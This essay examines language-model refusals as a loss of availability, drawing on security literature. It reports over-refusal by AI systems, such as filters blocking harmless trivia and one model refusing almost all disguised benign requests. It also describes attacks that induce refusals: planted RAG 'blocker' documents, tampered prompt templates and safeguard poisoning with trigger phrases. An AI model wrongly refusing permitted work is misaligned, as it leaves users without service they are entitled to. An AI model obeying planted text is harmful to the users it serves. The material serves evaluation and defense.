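# Availability and Refusal in the Safety Evaluation of Language Models

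## Refusals, safety scores and the three security properties

Companies that offer large language models to the public build them to decline some requests, such as a request for help with making a weapon. Researchers test this with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a rule for scoring the replies. Many of these benchmarks count harmful outputs, so a refusal either scores as a success or goes unexamined. But refusing a legitimate request denies service to someone entitled to it. In computer security, this is a loss of availability, the property that a service is usable on demand by those entitled to use it.

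Sometimes an outsider causes a loss of availability on purpose. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) set up systems that answered questions from large collections of Wikipedia articles and web pages. The questions were harmless, such as how many seasons a television series has or why France aided the United States in its war of independence. For each question, the researchers added one document to the collection. In one version of the attack, they wrote it to make the system refuse on the ground that an answer might encourage harmful content. The system often refused questions it had answered before they added the document, although every original article was still in the collection.

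The systems in these trials used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for each query.

1. An embedding model turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system has already done the same for every document in its collection.
2. The system compares the query's vector with each document's vector, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, and fetches the few documents that score highest. In most of the trials it fetched five.
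3. The language model receives the query together with those documents, inside a fixed set of instructions, and writes its answer from them.

A planted document's vector must therefore be close enough to the query's for the system to retrieve the document, and its text must keep the language model from using the other four documents to answer. Shafran and colleagues call such a document a blocker.

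A tester who counted harmful outputs would record no failure here, because the system produced no harmful text before or after the blocker arrived. The user might not notice a failure either, because language models routinely decline questions for lack of information or for safety, and a refusal, unlike a false answer, contains nothing to fact-check. That makes the attack attractive to someone like a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

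### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) defines the three properties into which computer security is usually divided. In it, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how federal agencies should rate their systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, and it fails when a stranger reads a bank customer's statement. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy information, and it fails when an intruder alters the customer's balance. Availability means that people can get at information and use it reliably and in time, and it fails when the bank's website is down on the day the rent is due. The document summarises a loss of availability as "denial of service".

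A bank could protect confidentiality and integrity very well by switching off its computers, since nobody could then read or alter its data over the network, but its customers could not pay their bills. A language model that refuses every request is in much the same position, so it matters whether a safety score would reveal the refusals.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that NIST also published, applies the three properties to generative AI, replacing confidentiality with privacy. It defines an attack on availability as one that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a model's outputs or functions. It adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its outputs. This category includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce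 something its developer trained it to withhold.

Much of what is called safety testing measures this fourth goal. Vassilev and colleagues list six public benchmarks for susceptibility to jailbreaks, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench. They also list a broad test of trustworthiness and a test of whether planted text can hijack an AI agent into doing malicious tasks. They describe none of the benchmarks on their list as a test of availability, even though availability is one of the four goals in their scheme.

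The two goals also differ in whom a refusal affects. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and a refusal denies them nothing they were owed. When an outsider plants text in a document that the system will fetch, the user is often the victim, according to the taxonomy. If that text makes the system refuse the user's request, the refusal itself harms the user.

### Where a refusal comes from

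A refusal is a response or filter block that declines the user's request. It can come from the trained model, a separate classifier that screens the traffic, or the application a company has built around both.

Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests in its own words, using human feedback on its replies and examples of requests paired with suitable responses. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish this safety training from guardrails, which operate outside the model while the service is running. Some guardrails are simple rules that match forbidden words. Others are guard models, which are separate classifiers that label requests or responses safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides a guard model's work into prompt moderation, which is judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and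 response moderation, which is judging whether the reply is unsafe, given the request.

Filters of this sort can block harmless questions even when there is no attacker. When Shafran and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ordinary trivia questions, it declined to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered the provider's filter for sexually explicit content. It declined to say whom a character ends up with in *That '70s Show* for the same reason.

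The surrounding application also adds refusals. It may reject a badly formed request before it reaches a model, or it may include standing instructions to decline. The RAG systems in the blocker trials instructed the model to reply "I don't know" whenever it could not provide an answer. This instruction is sensible, since the alternative is often an invented answer, but it also gives an attacker a ready-made failure to aim for.

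Refusals from these origins are returned in different ways, and some are hard to detect. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers building with Claude models, lists three forms. When a classifier steps in, the reply ends with a field that marks it as a refusal. When a request fails an input check, the programmer gets an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. The guide warns that a classifier's refusal has the status code of a successful request, so an operator who watches only error rates will miss it. A refused request in a batch is also marked "succeeded".

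A refusal in ordinary text is even harder to count, because a person or program has to read the reply to recognise it. Refusals vary so much in wording that Shafran and colleagues could not rely on a fixed list of phrases, and had a second language model judge whether each reply answered the question. Both the company running a system and the researchers who score it can therefore fail to notice lost service.

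### Two kinds of error

Every request in a safety test is, at least in principle, either harmful or legitimate, and the system either answers or refuses it. A legitimate request is one that the user is entitled to make and that the service's stated policy allows.

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | False negative: a harmful answer | Correct refusal |
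| **Legitimate request** | Correct answer | False positive: a wrongful refusal |

The terms are from medical testing, and "positive" means that the safeguard has detected harm. A false negative is unsafe content that the safeguard classifies as safe, and jailbreaks work by producing these. A false positive is safe content that it classifies as unsafe. When a false positive leads the system to refuse a legitimate request, this is a wrongful refusal, which many papers call a "false refusal" or "over-refusal".

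Each row of the table has its own rate. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal. In most safety benchmarks that goal is a harmful output, so the rate comes entirely from the top row. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses when nobody is attacking, and it comes entirely from the bottom row. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones to a system that refuses all 200. Its attack success rate is zero, the best possible score, and its wrongful refusal rate is 100 percent, the worst possible. The two rates have different denominators, and neither can be calculated from the other.

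Readers need to check the attacker's goal before comparing "success rates" across papers. Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied attackers who want a safeguard to block harmless prompts, so "success" in their results means a refusal. A high rate in their paper corresponds to the bottom row of the table, and a high rate in a jailbreak benchmark to the top row.

Whether a blocked request counts as a "false positive" depends on what the safeguard is supposed to catch. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to its model Fable 5.1, and that they would continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. The same document defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a benign request that the company means to block is not a false positive. Whether blocking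 it is a wrongful refusal depends on what the service's stated policy allows.

A large share of a safeguard's interventions can be unintended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change to a safeguard that had been switching users to a less capable model when they asked about biology, including everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut these switches by about 85 percent, which suggests that most of the earlier ones had been unwanted. A switch is milder than a refusal because the user still gets some answer. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, acknowledges that filters aimed narrowly at help with weapons of mass destruction may occasionally block legitimate requests outright.

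Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, filled in both rows for four small open models, which shows how much can be inferred about the bottom row from the top one. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then in a disguise familiar from jailbreak testing, which replaces ordinary letters with look-alike characters and adds a template that identifies the encoding. In plain text, two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and about a tenth of the benign ones.

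When the requests were disguised, the two models differed greatly only on the benign ones. Llama refused 99 percent of the harmful requests and Qwen 91 percent, so a test using only harmful requests would have scored Llama slightly higher. But Llama also refused 99 percent of the benign requests, compared with 30 percent for Qwen, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The researchers take no position on whether a model should refuse all text disguised this way, which few legitimate users would send, and they make no claim about the largest models. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary users are losing service. It is much stronger evidence that testing only harmful requests is a poor way to measure safety, because the model with the better safety score refused almost everything.

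Some developers do publish figures for both rows. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Together, such figures at least let a reader rule out blanket refusal. They don't cover the case of the planted document, because the wrongful refusal rate describes a system that nobody is attacking. An induced refusal is a wrongful refusal that someone other than the user deliberately caused. To detect it, a tester has to send the same legitimate requests with and without the attack and count those that the system answers without the attack but refuses with it. Shafran and colleagues scored their trials this way and discarded any question that the system had failed to answer without the attack.

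*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of attacks that make guard models reject safe inputs, reports that earlier work mainly hardened these classifiers against unsafe content that passes for safe. If evaluation has followed the same priorities, a system could improve its published safety score while becoming less useful to its legitimate users or to an attacker's targets. Do scores based on the harmful row of the table hide losses in the legitimate row, and if so, how large are those losses?

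## How computer security defines and evaluates availability

Computer security specialists already counted lost service as a harm in the 1970s, but they took longer to work out how to specify it. Their definitions help settle what a tester should count as lost service. The best-known American evaluation standard of the 1980s concentrated on secrecy, and is an early example of a security rating that left out lost service.

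Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information and "unauthorized denial of use". Denial of use occurs when an intruder stops an authorised user from reading or changing information, even if the intruder can't read or change it. Their examples were crashing the system, disrupting its scheduling algorithm and firing a bullet into the computer.

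By "unauthorized" they meant against the wishes of the person who controls the information. A shutdown is therefore a violation if a stranger forces it, but not if the owner does it for maintenance. They thought the biggest complication was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user of the machine. Many people shared one computer then, and sophisticated users of most systems knew at least one way to crash them.

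Saltzer and Schroeder included denial of use in their list of security violations, but they wrote mainly about controlling which programs can reach which information and checking who a user is. They acknowledged that this was a narrow view of security, and that a narrow view is dangerous.

NIST's FIPS 199 has agencies separately rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. A public page of flood warnings contains nothing confidential, but people badly need it during a flood, so an agency might rate its availability high. But the standard sets no threshold, such as a length of time or number of failed requests, at which poor service becomes a loss of availability, and a tester needs one.

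### Denial of service as a broken promise

In *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983), Virgil Gligor of the University of Maryland proposed a general definition of denial of service for operating systems and argued that no existing protection mechanism or model demonstrably solved the problem. Gligor traced every known instance to a dependency between users, in which one user's work can go right only if another's does.

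Yu and Gligor (1988), in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, defined denial of service in terms of waiting time. One group of authorised users denies service to another when it makes them wait longer than the service's intended and advertised waiting time. A service with an advertised wait of zero is in effect private, so no user can delay another. If the advertised wait is infinite, nobody has promised the users anything, so nobody can deny them the service.

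Most shared computers of the time guaranteed only a finite wait, meaning that every user would eventually get the service, with no set time limit. A maximum wait is stricter and makes failures detectable, because the system can start a timer when a request arrives and report a denial if the timer runs out. Millen (1992), in *A resource allocation model for denial of service*, also suggested probabilistic guarantees. For example, a service might guarantee answers to 99 percent of requests within ten seconds.

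Yu and Gligor advised against defining denial of service by system crashes. If one machine in a network crashes and another finishes the job in time, users still get the service they were promised. Service can also fail while every machine is running. For example, a scheduler that always picks the shortest job can leave a long one waiting for as long as short ones keep arriving. Drawing on Gligor's earlier work, they added that people outside the affected group may not notice the problem, and concluded that relying on a system's operators to notice it isn't enough.

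A promise about waiting also has to cover what the users owe. Suppose a computer centre lends out three tape drives, and one user takes all three and never returns them. The lending rules may be perfectly fair, but there is nothing left to lend. Yu and Gligor therefore argued that a service can't in general guarantee finite waits through its own rules, because it has no control over what users do elsewhere. They saw this as a difference from other security properties, and wrote the users' obligations into separate "user agreements". Their guarantee of a finite wait has three parts:

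1. The users keep the agreement. Here, that means returning every drive they borrow and returning no drive they don't hold.
2. If they do, the service's "simultaneity" policy ensures that each waiting user eventually gets the chances they need to proceed, such as a moment when enough drives are free.
3. The service's "fairness" policy ensures that a user who gets many such chances isn't passed over forever.

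Without all three, either the chances may never come or the service may keep giving them to somebody else.

Part of the agreement requires that, at every point, a user has borrowed at least as many drives as they have returned. The sequence borrow, return, borrow, borrow, return is acceptable, but borrow, return, return is not, because the user would be returning a drive they no longer have. This rule doesn't stop a user from keeping the last drive forever, so Yu and Gligor also required that every blocked request eventually go ahead. They didn't assume that users would follow the agreement, so where possible, separate code could check requests before they reached the service.

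Millen likewise limited the promise to "benign processes". In both versions, judging whether someone has lost service requires knowing what the service offered and whether the user met their own obligations.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who prove programs correct use "safety" in a technical sense, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 along with the term "liveness". A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. It is a safety failure if crossing streets both get a green light, and a liveness failure if a light stays red forever, although a driver waiting at it can't tell whether the light is broken or just slow.

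In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction. They treated one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could bring it back into P. There is an identifiable point at which the bad thing has happened, and nothing afterwards can undo it.
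- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that lies in P. However long the good thing has failed to happen, it still could.

Guaranteed service, meaning that every request eventually gets a response, is one of their examples of liveness. First-come-first-served is one of their examples of safety, because the bad thing is serving a later request before an earlier one. A queue that serves no requests therefore satisfies first-come-first-served.

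As with the queue, any system that does nothing satisfies every safety property of the usual kind, and this follows from the definition alone.

1. Let the system start in a state s₀ and stay there, so that its run is s₀, s₀, s₀ and so on without end.
2. Take any safety property P that the starting state hasn't already ruled out. Some run beginning s₀, s₁, s₂ must then satisfy P. Assume also, as Lamport did, that repeating a state makes no difference to whether a run satisfies P.
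3. Suppose that the idle run broke P. By the definition of safety, there would be some number n such that, after n copies of s₀, no continuation could satisfy P.
4. But n copies of s₀ followed by s₁, s₂ and the rest is the run from step 2 with its first state repeated, so it does satisfy P. This contradicts step 3, and the idle run therefore satisfies P.

The newsletter Computer Things slightly overstates the conclusion when it says that a system that "just sits there and does nothing" satisfies all safety properties, because the proof needs the assumption about repetition. Alpern and Schneider gave a counterexample that they counted as a safety property: a variable x has a different value in every two successive states. A system that does nothing violates this property immediately.

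Deadlines are a more important exception. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered two definitions of availability. If it means that nobody is denied a resource forever, it isn't a safety property, because any wait might still end. If it means that nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum, as Gligor proposed, it is a safety property, because the limit is exceeded at a definite moment. An idle system breaks that limit, since time passes even when nothing else changes. A tester who wants to detect lost service therefore needs a deadline, because no finite test can show that a system has broken a promise to answer "eventually".

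Schneider focused mainly on monitors, which watch a program run and halt it just before it breaks a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms are monitors. Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties. Making a monitor stricter therefore never causes it to violate the original policy, since it only forbids more runs. The strictest monitor forbids every run. Schneider warned that a stricter policy could have significant adverse consequences, because it may forbid runs that the original policy allowed. Monitors usually can't enforce even a deadline, although it is a safety property, because halting a slow program doesn't make it answer sooner.

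Everyday "safety" also includes harm from failing to act. If a fire engine never leaves the station, it will never run anyone over, but the town is not safe from fire. The technical sense of safety covers only the risk of running someone over. It is broader than the everyday sense in another way, because the "bad thing" can be as harmless as serving two people in the wrong order.

A full specification normally needs both safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For a program that computes an answer, safety means that it never stops with a wrong answer, and liveness means that it eventually stops. Yu and Gligor found both kinds of problem in denial of service. Users who can't make progress have a liveness problem, and users who receive incorrect service because of someone else's actions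 have a safety problem. On their account, a user can be denied service even when every request gets a reply.

### What the Orange Book rated

In the 1980s the US government rated commercial computer systems for use with classified information. It used the criteria in the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. The criteria defined four divisions, from D for minimal protection to A for the most comprehensive security.

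The department wanted manufacturers to build products that people could trust with sensitive data, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". It derived six fundamental requirements from a general statement of what a secure system does. A system needed an explicit security policy, labels showing how sensitive each item was, identification of users, and records that traced actions to the people responsible. The mechanisms that provided these had to be open to independent evaluation and protected against tampering.

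Availability is not one of the six requirements. The general statement was that only properly authorised people, or programs working for them, would be able to read, write, create or delete information, so a computer that gave nobody access would comply with it.

The department was open about this emphasis, which suited the job of guarding military secrets. A partial score causes trouble when people read it as a complete one, but the department did not present a product's rating as permission to use the product in any setting. Officials still had to assess each system for its particular mission.

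There is some evidence that the emphasis affected design as well as scoring. Yu and Gligor concluded that the "trusted computing base", the security-relevant core that evaluators examined most closely, did not appear to be suitably structured to prevent or detect denial of service. They pointed to two research systems, UCLA Secure UNIX and Hydra, whose designers had put the modules that allocate resources outside the trusted core. This was good practice for keeping the core secure, but it meant that code outside the core decided which users had to wait. Their argument is about how the systems were built, and it doesn't establish that users of highly rated systems got worse service.

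Security researchers generally neglected denial of service. Needham, a computer scientist who later wrote about a particular denial-of-service problem, observed that researchers had studied it much less than confidentiality or authenticity and had tended to dismiss it, and he admitted that he had done the same. Yu and Gligor complained that few practitioners considered it a security problem. They partly excused this because protecting data against corruption and building reliable machines had already removed many instances of it.

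Later criteria also covered availability. The American extension of the Orange Book to computer networks dealt with denial of service in its second part, on additional security services. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom then agreed on joint criteria, which the Department of Trade and Industry published in London as *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991). These treated availability as part of security, alongside confidentiality and integrity. Canada's 1993 criteria gave availability its own category.

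### Yield and harvest

Engineers who run large websites needed something they could measure every day. The traditional measure is uptime, the fraction of time for which a site is handling traffic. Brewer (2001), in *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services*, calculated it from the average time between failures and the average time a repair takes:

uptime = (time between failures − time to repair) / time between failures

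A site that fails once a week and takes an hour to repair has an uptime of 167/168, or about 99.4 percent. Telephone companies aimed for 99.99 percent or better, which allows about a minute of downtime a week.

Uptime treats all minutes alike, though many more people may be using a site at noon than at four in the morning. If a service receives 100 queries a second at its peak and 10 at its quietest, a one-minute failure loses 6,000 queries in one case and 600 in the other, while uptime falls by the same amount in both. Uptime also takes no account of how good the answers are. Fox and Brewer (1999), in *Harvest, yield, and scalable tolerant systems*, had already proposed two measures that separate these matters, and Brewer gave formulas for them:

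yield = queries completed / queries offered

harvest = data available / complete data

Yield is the share of requests that the service completes, and harvest is how much of the relevant data each answer reflects. Suppose a search service divides its index equally among 100 machines and receives 10,000 queries in an hour. One machine fails, and 500 queries time out for unrelated reasons. The yield is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95 percent. Each completed answer reflects 99 of the 100 parts of the index, so the harvest is 99 percent. The service handled traffic for the whole hour, so its uptime was 100 percent.

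The same fault can reduce either measure, depending on the design. Brewer compared two ways of running a service on two machines, with the following results when one machine fails at full load:

| Design | Yield | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine holds all the data | 50% | 100% |
| Each machine holds half the data | 100% | 50% |

Engineers traditionally preferred full copies because the answers remain complete after a failure. Brewer argued that both designs lose half their capacity. For services that mainly move data, the amount of data per query multiplied by the number of queries per second is roughly constant, so the operator of a damaged system can answer fewer queries fully or all of them partially. The operator can make either design look undamaged by reporting only one of the two measures.

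Brewer also applied harvest to features. For example, an auction site may lose its seller profiles while everything else works. Measuring harvest this way requires deciding what a complete answer would have been, which is easier for a database than for a service that writes prose. Yield and harvest are also averages, so they may barely change when an attacker blocks one user or removes the only page on a subject, even though the loss to the people affected can be total.

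### When a protective control shuts out its owner

Account lockout is a familiar defence against password guessing. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which a computer trying a million a second would exhaust in less than half a second. If a website locks an account for half an hour after five wrong attempts, an attacker can make only 240 guesses a day on that account, and trying every four-letter password would take more than five years.

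But someone who knows only the account's name can type five wrong passwords on purpose. The site then locks the account, even to an owner with the right password. By repeating this every half hour, the outsider can keep the owner out indefinitely without learning or altering anything in the account. This is denial of use as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it, and the control is working as its designer intended. A report that counted only break-ins would not include this failure.

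The designer could instead slow down guesses from the suspicious network address and keep accepting logins from other addresses. That stops someone with a single address from locking the owner out, but an attacker with thousands of addresses then gets many more guesses.

Meadows, in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*, described a related weakness in the protocols that computers use to establish each other's identity. An attacker can start many of these exchanges to tie up a server's resources. Because the attack happens before the server knows whom it is dealing with, Meadows argued, the server can't rely on the kind of access policy that Gligor and Millen had recommended, such as an agreement with users.

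Designers have long had a reason to prefer mistakes that keep people out. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. If an administrator forgets to put an employee on a list of people allowed in, the employee can't work and complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of people to exclude and forgets an intruder, the intruder gets in and doesn't report the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore called a mistaken refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected".

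That reasoning depends on a person who is wrongly refused access knowing that they are entitled to it and having someone to tell. Both were likely enough for an employee locked out of a file in 1975. The argument is weaker if people can't distinguish a mistaken refusal from a proper one, or if they go elsewhere instead of reporting it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so that a designer who departed from one would look carefully at the consequences.

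A similar choice arises when the control itself breaks. If a company's email filter crashes, the mail system can deliver messages unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or hold all messages until the filter recovers, which they call failing closed. An attacker who can crash the filter could get harmful mail through in the first case or stop the company's mail in the second. The better choice depends on which loss would be worse and which one people would notice sooner. A bank may reasonably hold up transfers when its fraud checks fail, while a hospital may want doctors to be able to open patients' records in an emergency even if the permission check is down.

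Sometimes the designer can apply different rules to different people. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. The door keeps out people in the street but lets people inside leave in an emergency, and an alarm goes off when they do.

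## Which refusals count as a loss of availability

Yu and Gligor judged denial of service by what a service had promised and what its users owed in return. The same approach works for a language model. A refusal is a loss of availability if three conditions hold:

1. The user is entitled to the service. They have an account if they need one, they haven't exceeded their quota and they have kept to the terms of use.
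2. The request falls within the service's stated policy. The operator has told users what the service won't do, and this request isn't among the exclusions.
3. The service doesn't deliver. The user doesn't get the kind of answer that the service offers, in the time it allows.

The first two conditions make a request legitimate. The third covers more than refusals, since a crashed server doesn't deliver either.

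A refusal can count as a loss of availability whether or not an attacker caused it. Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks an assistant to summarise tomorrow's appointments, and it declines. The receptionist has lost the same service whether a filter misclassified a note about flu shots or an intruder planted text in the calendar. But the clinic needs to know which happened, because an intruder may return with different text after the clinic has fixed the problem. It therefore makes sense to classify the cause separately, as an attack if an adversary deliberately brought about the failure and as a reliability fault if nobody intended it.

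The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks, not failures caused by design or implementation flaws without an adversary. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but it excludes ordinary wrongful refusals, however many people they affect.

### Applying the test

| Case | Legitimate request? | Service delivered? | Loss of availability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to help make a weapon | No | No | No |
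| Refusal of a harmless question, with no attacker | Yes | No | Yes, a reliability fault |
| Refusal of a harmless question because of a planted document | Yes | No | Yes, an attack |
| Fluent reply that leaves the question unanswered (a soft failure) | Yes | No | Yes, a fault or an attack |
| Timeout on an overloaded server | Yes | No | Yes, a fault or an attack |
| Definite but wrong answer | Yes | Yes, but badly | No, a failure of accuracy or integrity |
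| Refusal on a topic that the operator openly excludes | No | No | No |
| Refusal on a topic that the operator blocks without saying so | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refusal of an ambiguous dual-use request | Depends on the policy | No | Depends on the policy |

When a system refuses to help make a weapon, the user loses nothing that the operator offered. Similarly, a customer who has used up a monthly quota has no claim to more until the next month. But if a thief used up the quota with the customer's stolen password, the customer has lost the service without doing anything to forfeit it.

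If a RAG system is supposed to answer only from its own documents, "I don't know" is the correct reply when they don't contain the answer and a loss of availability when they do. A tester can't tell which case applies from the reply alone, and needs to know what the documents contain, or at least whether the system could answer the same question earlier.

It is harder to decide whether a wrong answer counts as a loss of availability. In a presentation on the NIST taxonomy, its lead author, Vassilev, put incorrect output under integrity, not availability. Yu and Gligor's wider view would also count some incorrect service as denial. Vassilev's narrower view is more useful for testing language models, because if every error counted as lost service, availability would measure the same thing as accuracy. Wrong answers also do a different kind of harm from missing ones, because people may act on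 them instead of continuing to look.

Testers can distinguish a wrong answer from a soft failure by checking whether the reply gives a definite answer to the question. If a user asks how many seasons a series had and the correct number is eight, "five" is a wrong answer, while "The series ran for several years and had many admirers" is a soft failure. Some replies will fall in between, such as a comparison of two contracts when the user asked about three. Brewer's harvest, the fraction of the relevant data that an answer reflects, suits these replies better than a yes-or-no judgment. Testers should write down their rule before they see the results.

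### When a refusal is the operator's policy

One argument that a refusal can't be an outage is that it is a policy decision. An operator who won't help with weapons has chosen not to, just as a shop may choose not to sell fireworks, and nobody would call that a breakdown in the shop's service.

This objection is right about refusals that follow from the stated policy, but the second condition already excludes those. It is wrong about other refusals. Google presumably didn't intend its filter for sexually explicit content to stop people asking where *Sex and the City* takes place. When an attacker induces a refusal, the operator hasn't decided anything about the request. The objection could cover these cases only if "policy" meant whatever the system does. No refusal could then be wrongful, and a service that refused everything would have perfect availability. The policy has to be stated because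 testers need a standard that is independent of the behaviour they are testing.

An attacker can also exploit the resemblance between a refusal and a policy. Zhang, Xiong and Mao consider an intruder who can alter files on a user's computer, including prompt templates, the fixed text that the user's software combines with whatever the user types. The intruder could shut the software down, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao note that tampering with the templates to cause refusals is stealthier. A program that won't start is obviously broken, whereas a refusal looks like a working safety measure.

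The policy must also be specific enough for users to tell, before they ask, whether a request is excluded. Anthropic warned that its cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some benign uses, but that warning doesn't identify which requests are excluded, so blocking a benign one still counts as a loss of availability. If a company instead announces that it won't write exploit code for anyone, those requests are no longer part of the service, and refusing them isn't a loss of availability even when they are benign.

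The digital rights organisation Access Now argues in *Artificial Insecurity* that a system that refuses all questions on a topic has "arguably an availability issue", since people can't use it as intended. Its examples include Google's chatbot Bard, which allegedly answered queries containing words such as "Gaza" with a stock statement that it was a language model and couldn't help, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which refused questions about Tiananmen Square. Access Now accepts that some refusals, such as those concerning self-harm or illegal activities, have legitimate safety reasons. It objects to arbitrary and opaque refusals in products that companies promote as a way to search the web, consult sources and do research.

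The argument for counting a refusal as a loss of availability is strong when the operator hides the restriction. A company that advertises a general research tool without mentioning excluded topics has offered answers on every topic, so all three conditions hold. A stock phrase about being unable to help worsens the problem because the user also can't tell whether the refusal comes from a rule or a malfunction. The cause is hard to classify because a hidden restriction is deliberate, but the operator is not an outsider attacking the system. A tester would do best to record undisclosed restrictions separately from both faults and attacks.

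Access Now's wording also counts blocks that the operator announces as losses of availability, but the three-condition test doesn't. If a chatbot's operator states on the front page that it doesn't discuss elections, a voter who asks about one hasn't lost anything the service offered. The voter may still think that such a widely used source ought to discuss elections, or that the exclusion amounts to censorship. Those are serious complaints about what the operator should offer, but a measure of availability can't settle them. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, which Access Now describes as a loss of availability for people who had formed emotional bonds with it. OpenAI announced the withdrawal, so it broke no promise of service unless it had promised to keep the model running.

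Dual-use requests, whose answers could serve good or bad ends, often expose gaps in a policy. For example, a hospital's IT staff might ask how a piece of malware spreads to protect patients' records, while a criminal might ask to copy the technique. If the policy lets anyone ask, refusing the hospital is a loss of availability, but if it reserves such answers for customers who have verified their profession, the refusal counts as a loss only once the hospital has done so.

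Refusals are harder to judge when a policy permits defensive work but gives the system no way to check who is asking. Refusing the hospital may then be reasonable given what the system could know, but the hospital has still lost a service it was entitled to. Similarly, banks sometimes freeze a traveller's card after an unusual purchase abroad, which may be sensible but leaves the traveller unable to pay with it. The three conditions establish what the user lost, not whether anyone was at fault. Where the policy doesn't cover ambiguous requests, a tester should report them as a separate group, since counting them as either harmful or legitimate would mean inventing a policy for the operator.

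### When the user can try again

A user who can rephrase the question or put it to a competitor's model may have lost very little. Having these alternatives affects how much harm a refusal does, but not whether the service failed to deliver. When a bank's website is down, a customer who lives next to a branch is better off than one who doesn't, but the website is down for both. FIPS 199 likewise separates the loss from the rating of its harm.

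Rephrasing a request may not get around a refusal caused by an attacker. If the attacker has altered a prompt template, the user's software adds the same text to every request, however the user words it. In a RAG system, a reworded query usually means much the same as the original, so the system may well fetch the same blocker document.

A user who is refused can't get the answer elsewhere if it is in a company's private records and only the company's own system can search them. Many requests also come from other programs, which may have no instructions for handling a refusal. Even a person with good alternatives has to suspect that the refusal is a mistake before trying them, and may give up if they take it for a rule.

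### Where integrity and availability overlap

An induced refusal often breaches integrity as well as availability. Someone who plants a document in a company's files without permission breaches the integrity of those files. If the company's assistant then refuses to answer an employee's question because of that document, the employee also loses service. The breach of integrity is harder to locate when the system draws on the open web, since the attacker may have had the right to publish the page. In that case the attacker has corrupted the model's input without altering anyone's records.

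The definitions in the NIST taxonomy overlap too. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in generative AI as interference that makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. A refusal that an attacker wanted fits this definition, but it also fits their definition of an availability attack because it disrupts someone else's access to the system's outputs. They acknowledge that attackers can use one technique for several goals, and their diagram lists some techniques more than once. In the text, though, their discussion of integrity covers both planted documents and hidden instructions that make a system suppress certain sources of information.

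If a tester can give each incident only one label, filing planted documents under integrity will remove the unanswered questions from the availability figures. Two labels avoid this, one for what the attacker changed and one for what the user lost. The formal definition of an attack in Zhang, Xiong and Mao keeps the two apart. Let u be the user's prompt and t the template, and let u ⊕ t be the full request that the software makes by joining them. The safeguard f returns 1 if it judges a request unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker may change the template to g(t), the safeguard to f′, or both. The attack succeeds completely if, for every prompt u in a set of safe prompts,

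f(u ⊕ t) = 0 and f′(u ⊕ g(t)) = 1

In this notation, g and f′ describe the tampering, and the change from 0 to 1 represents the loss of service. The user's prompt is the same in both halves, so the user did not cause the refusal.

The formula also shows how different attacks can all end in a refusal for the user. An attacker who alters only the template leaves f′ equal to f, and the operator or user can repair the damage by restoring the original text. An attacker who corrupts the safeguard's training data changes f and can leave the template alone, so restoring the template would not help. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also consider a combined attack, in which the attacker trains the safeguard to refuse whenever a certain innocent-looking phrase appears and then inserts that phrase into the template.

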